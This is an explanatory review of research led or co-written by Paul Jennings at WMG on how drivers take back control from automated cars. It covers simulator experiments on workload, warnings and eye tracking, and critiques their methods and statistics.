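# Paul Jennings's research on how drivers take back control from automated cars

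## The handover problem and Jennings's part in studying it

Paul Jennings is a professor at WMG, formerly the Warwick Manufacturing Group, a department of the University of Warwick in England. With the human factors researcher Stewart Birrell, several doctoral engineers and staff of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, he has co-written studies of drivers who supervise an automated car or take over from one. The studies all concern the handover, which is the whole transfer of control from the car to the driver. The takeover is the driver's part of the handover, which means resuming control of steering and speed and watching the road again.

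The handover problem arises only in cars that drive themselves part of the time, because their automation works only within limits. According to Clark, Stanton and Revell in *Directability, Eye-gaze, and the Usage of Visual Displays*, a driver may have to step in when the automation reaches a design, geographical or capability boundary.

A motorway exit is an everyday example. Suppose the car can drive itself only on the motorway, and the driver is reading a report. As the exit approaches, the car sounds a tone and displays a message to take the wheel. Engineers call this signal a takeover request, and regulators also call it a transition demand. The driver has to put down the report, find out which lane the car is in, check what is alongside and behind, and then steer into the slip road. At 70 mph, the car travels about 31 metres for each second this takes. The car can give early notice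 of an exit because the map shows it miles ahead, but there may be much less notice when a sensor fails or the lane markings run out.

### Watching the road at Level 2, looking away at Level 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself in set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in set conditions, but it does not rely on a human to take over in those conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere.

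The driver with the report would therefore be using a Level 3 car as intended but misusing a Level 2 car. Manufacturers' names for their systems do not always make this difference obvious. The IET's *Eye tracking system determines drivers ability to take back control from autopilot* points out that Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving both "require active driver supervision".

Supervising an automated car is difficult because people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works. *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1951 report on air traffic control in support of this point. Manufacturers try to hold the driver's attention by showing more information about what the car is doing. According to Ulahannan, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Using Glance Behaviour to Inform the Design of Adaptive HMI* (human-machine interface, the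 car's displays and controls), earlier research found that this can overload drivers and make them stop monitoring. Yet the same article notes that at Level 2 the driver is still responsible for noticing and responding to objects and events on the road.

At Level 3 the driver may well be busy with something else. *Effect of cognitive load on drivers' State and task performance* (Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) gives working, reading and watching a film as examples, and cites a 2014 survey in which about 45% of American and 32% of British drivers were willing to take up such demanding tasks in a self-driving car. These tasks can be hard to leave. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, reports in *Study tracks attention levels of drivers using auto-pilot mode* that people engrossed in a screen took longer to respond to tones, even when they knew they should be ready. Jennings was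 not involved in that study.

The studies by Jennings and his co-authors divide mainly between these two levels, and results from one do not transfer automatically to the other. A Level 2 driver should already have a picture of the traffic when something goes wrong, and may get no takeover request at all. A Level 3 driver gets a request but may have to build that picture from nothing. So an experiment on where supervising drivers look says little about how many seconds a reader needs to recover. Nor do those seconds settle what a Level 2 system should do, since its driver was never meant to be reading. (Some Level 2 drivers will read anyway, of course, and from the driver's seat the two cases then look much alike.)

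The trust experiment by Khastgir and colleagues simulated a Level 4 car, so it fits neither level. Participants sat in the front passenger seat holding a stop button, so none of them took over the steering.

### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

Takeover time runs from the takeover request until the driver resumes control. Stabilisation time runs from that moment until a measure of driving or of the driver's body levels off. If the driver at the exit starts steering four seconds after the tone, and the car's weaving within its lane takes another fifteen seconds to settle, the takeover time is four seconds and the stabilisation time for weaving is fifteen. Heart rate might settle earlier or later than the weaving, so one handover can give several stabilisation times.

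Workload, which some of the papers call "cognitive load", is the mental effort that tasks demand of the driver. Reading the report adds to it before the request, and the slip road adds more afterwards. A lower workload is not always better, because Melnicuk and colleagues note that both very low and very high arousal go with poor performance on difficult tasks. A driver who has sat idle for an hour may therefore be no readier than one who was reading.

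Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening around the car, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver can take over quickly and still lack it. The driver at the exit may have both hands on the wheel and hold the lane well without having seen a motorcycle alongside, or may have seen it but failed to work out that it is heading for the same slip road. A sensor in the steering wheel would register a prompt takeover in both cases.

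The gap is hard to measure. Geitner (2018), in *New Knowledge and Methods for Mitigating Driver Distraction*, separates the visible effects of distraction from the invisible ones. If a driver misses a speed sign and fails to slow down, an observer can see the result. If a driver fails to check every street at a junction but nothing is coming, the observer sees no effect, and only hindsight could show whether the driver looked carefully enough. Asking drivers does not solve this either. Geitner cites a 2008 study in which people's ratings of their own distraction did not match the decline in their driving. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence such as reaction times, glances, lane keeping and heart rate. Steady steering after a handover is good evidence that the steering has recovered, but weaker evidence that the driver understands the traffic.

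### Who did the work, and who paid for it

Jennings worked in the private sector before he joined WMG in 1992. By February 2020 he was head of its Intelligent Vehicles Research Directorate and interim director of research, according to *Five week focus on Education*, an interview-based profile by the recruitment consultant James (2020). The University of Warwick's *Accelerating the safe deployment of automated driving technologies* (2022) describes him as leading WMG's research on testing methods and safety standards for automated vehicles. Drivers are only one of his subjects. The online bibliography *Paul A. Jennings* lists at least 56 papers from 1990 to 2024, including work on car sounds, hybrid powertrains and battery cells. It also lists a 2020 paper on the causes of accidents in driver-vehicle interaction, which uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that considers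 unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

Jennings is usually a supervisor and co-author on the driver studies. The lead authors are mostly doctoral engineers, and the findings are the teams' work. Claudia Geitner's doctoral report names Jennings and Birrell as academic mentors and Lee Skrypchuk of Jaguar Land Rover as industrial mentor. Arun Ulahannan's doctoral report, *Information Requirements for Future HMI in Partially Automated Vehicles* (2019), lists Jennings among four academic supervisors and Simon Thompson, who also worked for Jaguar Land Rover, as industrial supervisor. James reports that Jennings dislikes the word "supervisor" and prefers "mentor", because he thinks the doctoral candidate has to lead the project.

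Birrell is the other regular co-author. In 2016 he was an assistant professor at WMG. By January 2020 he had moved to Coventry University, his affiliation in *Designing an Adaptive Interface* (Ulahannan, Jennings and colleagues, 2020), an eye-tracking study of partial automation. Coventry now lists him as professor of human factors for future transport. The collaboration continued after his move. The paper by Melnicuk and colleagues has one author each from Lotus Cars, Jaguar Land Rover, Warwick and Coventry.

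Jaguar Land Rover funded some of this research and its staff co-wrote some of it. *User expectations of partial driving automation capabilities* (2019), an interview study by Ulahannan, Cain and colleagues, has seven authors, three of whom were company staff. The company paid for the 2022 glance study in full and sponsored the 2020 eye-tracking study. It also supported Geitner's doctorate and the experiment by Melnicuk and colleagues, together with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder. The trust experiment was less connected to the company, as all four of its authors worked at WMG and they credit an EPSRC grant.

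The company was involved in designing some of the experiments. In *The comparison of auditory, tactile, and multimodal warnings*, Geitner, Biondi and colleagues (2019) tested vibration against a warning sound. Geitner reports that the sponsor supplied the sound, which it uses in cars on the road. Melnicuk and colleagues worked with industrial partners to choose the length and display of their takeover warning. They recruited participants by email at the university and at Jaguar Land Rover.

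This has advantages, because engineers learn more from testing a sound already in use than from testing an arbitrary beep. But a carmaker helped choose the research questions, and questions less useful to it may have gone unasked. Volunteers from a carmaker and a university may also be more at ease with new technology than most drivers. Sponsorship does not seem to have kept out unwelcome results, since Geitner and colleagues report slower reactions to vibration alone than to the ordinary warning sound. Replication by a group with no stake in the product would still be more reassuring.

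### The 3xD simulator

Melnicuk's team and Khastgir's team both ran their experiments in WMG's 3xD simulator. A full-size car, a Range Rover Evoque in these two studies, sits inside a cylindrical screen 8 metres across and 3 metres high, so the driver sees a road in every direction. Part of the scenery comes from a laser scan of 30 miles of real roads around Coventry. EPSRC provided £3.2 million for the simulator and industry provided £1 million, according to The Engineer's *UK team awarded £4.2m to develop world leading driving simulator*. Jaguar Land Rover's chief executive, Ralf Speth, launched the simulator, which WMG said at the time would be the centrepiece of a research centre it shares with Jaguar Land Rover and Tata Motors' European technical centre.

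WMG wanted the simulator to test a car's technology as well as the person using it. Birrell (2016), in *Academic Insight*, explained that testing of automated systems had lagged behind their development. The designers wanted to be able to put any vehicle, including prototypes, into the simulator and enclose it in a Faraday cage, which blocks outside radio signals, so that they could feed the car imitation GPS or wi-fi signals.

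Simulators let handover researchers present every participant with the same exit or hazard without anyone getting hurt. However, people who know they cannot be hurt may take less care. Khastgir and colleagues tried to offset this with a points game that heavily penalised collisions, but they say that whether their results transfer to real roads needs separate evaluation. Simulator sickness or technical trouble stopped eight of their 56 volunteers from finishing, and Melnicuk and colleagues had to exclude four of 42 for similar reasons.

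The main experiments and interview studies differ in automation level as well as in method:

| Lead author and year | Automation level | Method and number of participants | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khastgir and colleagues, 2018 | Level 4 | Simulator rides with trust ratings; 56 recruited, 48 completed | Does telling people what a system can and cannot do change their trust in it? |
| Geitner and colleagues, 2019 | Self-driving scenario | Simulator rides ending in emergency braking; 45 | How do sound, vibration and the two combined compare as warnings to an absorbed driver? |
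| Ulahannan and colleagues, 2019 | Level 2 | Five simulated events, each followed by an interview; 25 | What do drivers expect of partial automation, and what information do they want? |
| Ulahannan and colleagues, 2020 | Level 2 | Eye tracking | How does drivers' use of information change over time? |
| Melnicuk and colleagues, 2021 | Level 3 | Simulator drives with a memory task before takeover; 42 recruited, 38 analysed | How does workload before a handover affect the driver and the driving afterwards? |
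| Ulahannan and colleagues, 2022 | Level 2 | Eye tracking | Where do drivers look, and how should a display adapt to that? |

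## The simulator experiment on driving after a takeover

Melnicuk and colleagues, including Jennings, studied whether a demanding task before a handover affects driving afterwards, and for how long. Theirs is the only experiment in the table above that followed drivers of a Level 3 car through a handover and into manual driving. Their main finding, which needs a good deal of qualification, was that driving took up to 22 seconds to return to normal.

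### A memory task, a countdown and a minute of driving

The team analysed data from 38 people, whose mean age was 33.5. Only two were over 50, and 26 were men. Each participant made six drives in the simulator, three in a town and three on a motorway.

Each drive began with about two and a half minutes of automated driving. After 30 seconds, a phone on the windscreen began showing single digits, each for 2.25 seconds with a beep, and the driver had to answer aloud. This is the n-back task, a standard way of loading a person's memory. After the digits 4, 7 and 2, the right answer is 2 in the 0-back version, 7 in the 1-back and 4 in the 2-back. Drivers did four sets of ten digits, which took just under two minutes. They did each version once in town and once on the motorway, in random order.

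Then a ten-second countdown appeared, with a picture of hands on a steering wheel and a spoken message. Participants were told to wait until the countdown finished, when the car released control by itself. Everyone took over after ten seconds, so there are no takeover times to report. The team was interested in planned handovers and did not test emergencies.

A minute of manual driving followed. The town had a 30 mph limit, dense traffic, roundabouts and spoken directions. On the motorway the driver only had to stay in the nearside lane of a straight road at up to 70 mph. (The authors describe this road as free of traffic but also report the distance to a car in front, so there must have been at least one.)

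Participants wore a Polar H10, a consumer heart monitor on a chest strap. After each drive they filled in the Driving Activity Load Index, a questionnaire on which they rated six kinds of demand, such as time pressure and stress, from 0 to 20. Ratings and mistakes both rose with the task's difficulty, as the team intended. Drivers got 18.6% of the 2-back answers wrong on the motorway and 29% in town.

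The easiest condition was reading digits aloud, and the experiment included no drive without a task and no drive that was manual from the start. Researchers can therefore compare a harder task with an easier one, but they have no record of how these people normally drive in this simulator.

### How the method finds the moment a signal settles

Earlier researchers had cut the driving into five-second blocks and compared them. The team wanted a finer answer, so it devised a method that works in steps of one second:

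1. Average the measure, say lane position, for each second of manual driving. This gives 60 values, or bins.
2. Choose a candidate second, starting with the fifth. Keep the earlier bins as they are, and merge everything from the candidate second onwards into a single mean.
3. Fit a straight line through these points and note its R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line.
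4. Repeat for every later candidate. The second with the highest R² is the stabilisation time.

To see why this works, suppose a signal has ten bins with the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. The signal climbs steadily and levels off at the sixth second.

| Candidate second | Points on the graph | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.83 | 0.980 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 0.977 |

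The signal stabilises at second 6, the only second at which all the points lie on one line. At second 5, the merged mean is too high for the line because it already includes the plateau. At second 7, the climb includes part of the plateau and is no longer straight.

A weakness of the method is that some second will normally have the highest R² even if nothing has settled. If the ten values rose from 1 to 10, the best fit would come at second 9, the last candidate. The team knew that the method only makes sense for a signal that leaves its normal level and comes back, and it checked the curves by eye first. It did not try to find a settling time for speed or following distance, because neither had levelled off by the end of the minute.

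By this method, a driver also counts as "stabilised" if their weaving levels off at a bad value. Without a normal drive for comparison, nobody can tell whether the driver has recovered.

### What settled, and when

The motorway results were as follows. Heart rate variability here is the version that uses differences between successive heartbeats over a moving ten-second window.

| Measure | After 0-back | After 1-back | After 2-back |
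|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lane position | 13 s | 17 s | 22 s |
| Standard deviation of lane position (weaving) | under 5 s | under 5 s | 10 s |
| Heart rate | 23 s | 18 s | 16 s |
| Heart rate variability | 23 s | 19 s | 21 s |
| Speed and following distance | did not settle | did not settle | did not settle |

The lane measures took longer to settle after harder tasks. The two entries of "under 5 s" are reasonable guesses. The method returned no time for them, and the authors suppose that weaving had settled before the fifth second, the earliest point at which the method can detect settling.

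Heart rate settled in about 20 seconds over all the drives, but on the motorway it showed the opposite pattern, settling sooner after harder tasks. The fastest motorway heart rates during automation came with the 1-back task, which counts against the explanation that harder tasks had already raised drivers' heart rates and left them less far to climb. In town the times were 23, 36 and 15 seconds, with no pattern, which the authors attribute to the unevenness of town driving. They still count the heart results as support for their hypothesis that earlier workload affects how long the driver's state takes to settle. This is a generous reading, because a difference in any direction would have fit the hypothesis.

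Most of the differences in driving were small. Average speed differed by less than half a mile per hour between the easiest and hardest tasks. The paper gives the difference in following distance as 5 metres in one place and 3 in another, but does not treat either as critical to safety. Mean lane position moved about 30 millimetres towards the centre of the lane after the harder task, which does not suggest impaired driving.

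The researchers were worried by how much drivers weaved. The standard deviation of weaving was more than 40 millimetres higher after the 2-back task than after the 0-back task, and every value was above the 0.2 to 0.3 metres that they take as the limit of normal driving. Only the difference between the two tasks can be attributed to the memory task. Drivers who had only been reading digits aloud in the 0-back task also exceeded the limit, so exceeding it isn't evidence that the memory task made driving unsafe. People may weave after any handover, or this simulator may be hard to steer straight.

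### Averaged curves and very large F values

Each stabilisation time comes from one averaged curve, and the team gives no range around it, so it is unclear whether the gap between 13 and 17 seconds would appear with a different set of 38 drivers. Three numbers fall into the expected order one time in six by chance. The team could have estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the times for many random resamples of its drivers.

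An average also hides the slowest drivers, whom designers should worry about most. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system built around the mean will give some people too little time. Stabilisation times probably have a similar tail. If so, withdrawing lane-keeping help after 22 seconds would be too early for many drivers.

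Another problem with the lane-position times is that the team cut the first ten seconds of mean lane position and the first three seconds of weaving before calculating them. They did this to remove the jolt of people gripping the wheel and correcting their position. The resulting curve is cleaner, but a handover study ought to measure a jolt at 70 mph too.

It is also unclear whether the lane-position times start at the takeover or ten seconds later. For heart rate variability, the researchers cut the first ten seconds and say they added them back to the result. They do not say this for lane position, and a time of 13 seconds is hard to obtain that way, because it would leave only three bins for a method that needs five. If the lane-position times start at the tenth second, drivers took 23, 27 and 32 seconds from the takeover. The order of the tasks would be the same, but "up to 22 seconds"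 would be ten seconds too short.

The significance tests are weaker evidence than they look. All 38 people did all the tasks, but the team used tests meant for separate groups of people. This does little harm to the questionnaire results, because each driver gave one set of ratings per drive and ignoring the pairing usually makes real differences harder to detect. The results for the driving measures are harder to trust. The F value, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, was 433 for speed and 716 for following distance. If each of the 38 drivers contributed one average speed, their speeds would have to vary by less than a tenth of a mile per hour for a difference of 0.4 mph to produce an F of 433, and people's speeds vary more than that.

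The likely explanation is that the analysis counted every moment of driving as a separate observation, though this is an inference. The data held 64 samples per second, so a minute of driving by 38 people gives about 146,000 samples per task. With that many samples, drivers could vary by about 4 mph and still produce the reported F. But samples taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so they are little evidence of whether other drivers would behave the same way. The degrees of freedom would settle the question, but the paper does not report them.

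Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication, and it is not rare in the field. In *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, a simulator study published online in November 2025, Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues criticise another takeover experiment for it. That experiment had 102 participants, but its degrees of freedom implied more than 500.

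The findings on driving are also narrower than the design suggests. The team left driving performance in the town out of the analysis because events there depended on speed, so drivers took over in different places. The findings therefore cover only lane keeping on a straight motorway. The team did not measure situation awareness. They did not track drivers' eyes or ask what they had noticed, and no hazard appeared on the motorway to test their awareness.

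The experiment gives some reason to think that a harder task before a planned handover leads to slightly worse steering for a while afterwards, but it does not establish how long the effect lasts.

### Heart monitors as a gauge of readiness

A car can assess its driver partly from the steering during manual driving but not under automation, so Melnicuk and colleagues used heart signals. In papers from 2016 and 2017, Melnicuk and co-authors including Birrell had found that heart rate variability responds to a driver's workload, and they had built a phone application to collect the signals. The 2021 experiment used that application, which the team released as open source.

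The authors hoped that a car could use such readings to adapt the handover. If it detected that the driver's workload was high, it could leave lane-keeping assistance on longer, then pass control over gradually once the driver had settled.

The results give this idea limited support. In town, heart rate rose and its variability fell as the task got harder, which the team had expected. On the motorway this pattern did not hold, and only the easiest and hardest tasks could be consistently told apart. The team suggests that the motorway left people with too little to do, so some extra work brought them closer to a good level of alertness. During the ten-second countdown, heart rate did not differ between the tasks. The team concludes that heart measures are unlikely to be useful for judging handovers this short, and recommends reaction times or glances instead. Heart rate variability also has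 a built-in delay, since a ten-second window does not cover only manual driving until ten seconds after the driver takes over.

Motorway drivers' heart rate stabilised soonest after the 2-back task, but that was also when their lane position took longest to stabilise. A car that withdrew its help once heart rate was steady would therefore do so earliest after this task, even though the drivers' steering still needed support.

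Heart monitoring could still be useful in combination with other signals. Liang and colleagues class wearable heart trackers as an "emerging" way to predict takeover time, note that movement can interfere with them, and advise designers to treat them as optional. They consider steering and pedal sensors much better validated. The adaptive handover would require a car to judge an individual driver's workload from their pulse, and even a dependable difference between group averages would not show that this is possible.

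### Why other experiments give other answers

In *Transition to manual*, the study that Melnicuk and colleagues set out to improve on, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found a longer time. They analysed 37 drivers in the University of Leeds simulator. The automation switched off either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, although they kept their lane more steadily when the switch-off was predictable.

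Some of the gap between 22 and 40 seconds comes from when each experiment started timing. The 40 seconds at Leeds include the ten or so that drivers took to begin steering properly after the automation switched off. In the Warwick experiment, the equivalent ten seconds passed during the countdown, before timing began. Adding them gives 32 seconds from the first warning, not far from the Leeds figure.

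Later studies report shorter times, mostly for different things:

- **Steering and speed:** Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined two simulator experiments on city roads and found that both settled within eight to ten seconds. Heart rate and skin conductance took longer.
- **Mental load:** Li, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilization Time after Mode Switch in Conditionally Automated Driving*, timed how fast 28 drivers responded to a simple signal while driving, since a busy mind responds more slowly. Responses returned to normal 10 to 15 seconds after the takeover.
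- **The driver's own opinion:** Gruden and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues, who asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt in full control. The averages in three experiments were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds.

The longest-lasting effect was in a 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, also described by Gruden and colleagues, in which about a quarter of the drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes. There is no reason to expect all these studies to give the same figure, and even the direction of change can differ. Heart rate rose after the takeover at Warwick, but in the two-second comparisons in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* it fell by up to 3.8 beats per minute over the first dozen seconds.

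The more serious disagreement is about whether workload matters at all. Goodridge and colleagues put 37 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that let them take their hands off the wheel. The drivers did a 2-back task in one drive and just watched the road in the other. At some takeover requests, the car in front braked, leaving three or five seconds before a collision. The 2-back task had no consistent effect on how fast people braked, how hard they braked or how much they weaved during the next 30 seconds. But when drivers had three seconds rather than five, they braked about an eighth of a second sooner and then weaved more, with a standard deviation of lane position of 0.36 metres against 0.25.

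The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for this, including urgency. Goodridge and colleagues suggest that braking for a car that looms ahead is close to a reflex, and that a memory task interferes only with actions that need thought, such as deciding whether to change lane. This may well explain their own result, but it explains the Warwick result less well, because experienced drivers also hold a lane on a straight motorway without much thought. The memory task at Warwick had also been over for ten seconds before anyone took the wheel, so its effect ought to have been weaker there.

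The form of the task is perhaps a better explanation. Warwick's drivers read their digits from a phone, while the Leeds drivers could keep their eyes on the road throughout. Gruden and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Choi and colleagues in which mental load delayed a lane change after the takeover, but visual load made the steering less steady once the lane change was over. The Warwick team also found unsteady steering. However, the phone showed the same kind of digits in all three versions of the task, so visual load explains the difference only if the harder versions kept drivers looking at the phone for longer. Drivers did rate the harder versions as more visually demanding on the motorway, though the difference in town was not significant.

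The results may also be compatible. For the three-second events, the uncertainty around the estimate by Goodridge and colleagues runs from roughly 29% less weaving after the 2-back task to 29% more. The increase at Warwick, around 10% of the level at which weaving settled, is well within that range. An experiment with 37 drivers could easily miss an effect of that size, and counting time samples as observations could easily make the effect look more certain than it is.

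Liang and colleagues found the same problem across the literature. Researchers have no agreed measure of a good takeover, and they can reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they choose. To study workload, Goodridge and colleagues propose testing an overtaking manoeuvre, where the driver has to check the mirrors and make a decision. A planned handover that ended in a lane change through traffic would also show whether drivers had seen the other cars.

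## Warning tests, eye tracking and interviews: what drivers notice

Drivers have to notice a warning before they can respond to it and take over. Geitner and colleagues, including Jennings, compared three warnings for people absorbed in another task in a self-driving car: a sound, a vibrating seat, and both at once. Participants had to press the brake pedal when they noticed the warning, but they did not steer or drive on afterwards, so the experiment covers only the first step of a takeover.

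### A sound, a vibrating seat or both

According to Geitner's doctoral report, the 45 participants, most of them aged 20 to 39, sat in a racing seat in front of three screens. Their simulated car drove itself in a convoy, with two cars ahead and one behind. At random moments a warning came on, and two seconds later the leading car braked, then the car behind it. Each five-minute ride had eight warnings, although the published abstract describes the scenario as "culminating in an emergency brake event". Everyone took nine rides, one for each combination of the three warning types and three tasks.

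Each task occupied one sense. In the visual task, letters flashed on a tablet for 40 milliseconds each, and the participant tapped the screen on seeing a number. In the auditory task, a voice quickly read out letters and numbers. In the tactile task, the participant held a small motor in each hand and tapped when both buzzed together. The team had tried several speeds on 18 people and chosen versions that felt about equally demanding, but people in that pilot caught 81% of the visual targets, 45% of the auditory ones and 37% of the tactile ones.

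The team also matched the warnings. The vibration had the same length and rhythm as the sound, and nine people judged when the two were equally intense. (The team gave up an earlier design, a cushion with built-in motors, because it vibrated differently depending on the sitter's weight.)

The average reaction times were as follows:

| Task | Sound | Vibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1.23 s | 1.30 s | 1.25 s |
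| Auditory | 0.78 s | 0.78 s | 0.75 s |
| Tactile | 1.27 s | 1.33 s | 1.28 s |

During the visual and tactile tasks, people reacted 0.05 to 0.07 seconds more slowly to vibration alone than to the other warnings. A car at 70 mph travels about two metres in that time. During the auditory task, reaction times to the three warnings did not differ significantly. The task affected reaction times far more than the warning did. People reacted about half a second sooner when their task was to listen, a difference of about 15 metres at 70 mph. The reason is unclear, since people in the pilot had found listening about as demanding as the other tasks.

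Geitner tested whether a warning is harder to notice when it uses the same sense as the task. Multiple resource theory predicts this because it holds that two things compete more for attention when they arrive through the same sense. The results give the theory little support. People were slow to react to vibration during the tactile task, as the theory predicts, but they were just as slow to react to it during the visual task. The warning sound also did no worse than the vibration when people were listening to a voice.

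Adding vibration to the sound did not make people react faster, but they missed fewer warnings. They missed 11 sounds, four vibrations and four combinations, out of more than a thousand warnings of each type. Even if the sound and the combination were equally easy to miss, a split as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about one time in eight. False reactions were clearly most common with vibration alone, at 43, compared with 20 for the combination and 19 for sound alone. Participants rated the combination both the most noticeable and the most startling.

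The reaction times are probably shorter than they would be on the road, because participants had practised responding and a warning came about every 40 seconds. A driver who has been reading for an hour won't be expecting one. The response was also simple. Goodridge and colleagues' suggestion that braking is close to a reflex applies here too, and a warning that is good at making people brake may not help them choose a lane.

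Drivers also need to be in contact with whatever is vibrating. Another of Geitner's experiments tested pulses through the accelerator pedal of a stationary car with 36 people. Thick-soled boots made no significant difference, but older participants missed more of the shortest pulses, and the pulses that nobody missed tended to feel uncomfortable. A driver in an automated car may not have a foot on the pedal, so the seat is a more sensible place for a takeover request.

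### What supervising drivers say they want

A Level 2 car may give no warning, so the driver has to spot the problem on the road or on the display. Designers have to decide how much the display should show, because a driver given too little information cannot tell whether the car has detected a hazard, and one given too much may stop looking. Ulahannan and colleagues interviewed people about what they would want to see.

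The 25 participants were all students or staff at Warwick, and 22 were under 30. They sat in the 3xD simulator for an eight-minute drive with the car's own displays switched off. The researchers told them beforehand what a partially automated car can and cannot do, and that they had to monitor it. During the drive, the car offered to take control, drove through heavy traffic, crossed a junction, followed another car and handed control back. After each of these five events, the researchers paused the drive and asked what information the participant would expect, and when, where and how the car should present it.

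The team analysed the answers with grounded theory, which builds categories from what people say rather than testing a hypothesis. Two researchers independently gave the remarks short labels, then compared the labels and grouped them into themes. For example, one participant wanted to know how long the car could drive itself. The researchers gave that remark its own label and put it in a theme about the state of the handover, which had 95 mentions. The most common theme, with 174 mentions, was the car's information about its surroundings, such as the traffic and the road ahead.

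Two researchers then sorted the participants into two groups. Fifteen had "high information preferences". While the car was driving, they wanted to check that it was working properly, for instance by seeing that it had detected a traffic light. The other ten had "low information preferences". Some of them wanted information only when they had to take over, and others asked for extras, such as seeing where their friends were and chatting with them. Both groups wanted the same things at the two handovers.

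The low-information group is the worrying one, because a Level 2 driver has to monitor the car's driving and these participants had just been told so. But the groups may differ less than the division suggests. The researchers divided them by judgement, and the division partly reflects how much people talked. Someone who says little in an interview may still watch a display carefully. The researchers support the division by noting that the high-information group made four to five times as many relevant remarks, but that group was also larger, and the difference per person is roughly two to three times.

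The participants all preferred a spoken message to a generic sound because they found speech easier to understand, but the warning they prefer may not be the one that helps them most. A sentence takes longer to hear than a beep, and Geitner's team did not test speech. A reaction-time experiment would be needed to show whether the clearer message is worth the delay. The authors also suspect that the realistic car interior limited participants' imagination, since most of their ideas resembled displays they already knew.

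### Two eye-tracking experiments behind four papers

Ulahannan and others tracked drivers' eyes over several days to find out which information drivers use, rather than which they request. They published the results in four papers, which cover only two experiments with 44 participants in all.

The first experiment had 17 participants who came on five consecutive days. It is the basis of the 2020 eye-tracking study by Ulahannan and colleagues and of a conference paper on trust, *The interface challenge for semi-automated vehicles* (2019). The second had 27 participants who came on three days, and Ulahannan and colleagues reported it in their glance study. A book chapter, *The interface challenge for partially automated vehicles* (2020), combines the two groups for a total of 44 participants. The publication list in Ulahannan's doctoral report confirms the overlap and shows that Jennings co-wrote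 the eye-tracking and glance studies but not the conference paper or the chapter.

Participants in both experiments supervised a simulated Level 2 car and had to be ready to take over. A tablet beside the steering wheel showed nine items in a grid. Eye-tracking glasses recorded fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

The first experiment imitated a commute. Participants rode the same 13-minute route once on the first day and twice on each of the other days, and the car never needed their help. The second used nine different drives on motorways, country roads and town streets. Six were uneventful, and three included a handover or a warning.

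Drivers spent little time on the tablet in either experiment. In the first, the share of time was 2.87% on the first day and 1.75% on the last, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, it was 3.45% overall. The authors infer that people supervised the car mainly by watching the road, but the reported results are for the tablet and do not show how well anyone watched the road.

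The nine items, and how often drivers looked at them as the days passed, were:

| Item | What it showed | Five-day experiment | Three-day experiment, uneventful driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action explanation | In words, what the car was doing and why | No overall change | No change |
| Automation indicator | Whether the automation was on | More looks | Fewer looks |
| Battery | Remaining charge | No change | Fewer looks |
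| Energy use | Current consumption | No change | Fewer looks |
| Hazard scanner | Hazards the car had detected | Fewer looks | No change |
| Navigation | Route and next manoeuvre | Fewer looks | No change |
| Road signs | The next sign ahead | No change | Fewer looks |
| Traffic | Traffic level ahead | No overall change | No change |
| Vehicle warnings | Faults and dangers | No change | No change |

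Drivers' use of three items did not change in either experiment. Their use of every other item changed in only one experiment, or rose in one and fell in the other.

In a doctoral report, Ulahannan nevertheless concludes from these experiments that as drivers gain experience, they look less at information about what the car will do next and more at information confirming that it is working now. The first experiment fits this quite well, since looks at the hazard scanner fell from 16.4 on the second day to 2.9 in 26 minutes of driving on the fifth. The uneventful drives in the second experiment do not fit it, because three of the four items that drivers looked at less described the car's current state.

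Ulahannan attributes the difference to the second experiment's varied routes and handovers, which gave drivers a reason to keep checking what lay ahead. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different eye trackers, and the first counted only fixations of at least 200 milliseconds, while the second counted all those over 60.

The daily totals in the first experiment can also mislead, because the first day had one drive and the others had two. Looks at the action explanation went from 13.8 on the first day to 11.7 on the last. The paper treats this as no overall change, but looks per drive fell by more than half. The hazard scanner results do not have this problem, since the second and fifth days had the same amount of driving.

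### Where drivers looked when something happened

The second experiment included two kinds of handover. In one, the car gave drivers two minutes' notice that they would have to take over because of roadworks. In the other, they had to take over immediately. Participants then drove for a minute. The study reports where they looked, but not how well they took over or drove.

After the two-minute warning, drivers looked at the action explanation 22 times a minute, about nine times as often as in uneventful driving. After the emergency handover, they looked at it three times as often as usual, and much less at the map, the traffic level and the road signs.

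Ulahannan and colleagues conclude that drivers want to know both what the car is doing and why. A simpler explanation for at least part of the increase is that the words on the screen had just changed. Drivers looked at the vehicle warnings three times as often even after a message about cold weather that required no action. Text also takes several fixations to read, while an icon may need only one. In both papers the authors argue that the explanation did not stand out unduly, because individual fixations on it lasted no longer than those on other items. But longer text mostly produces more fixations rather than longer ones, so the explanation could still have stood out unduly.

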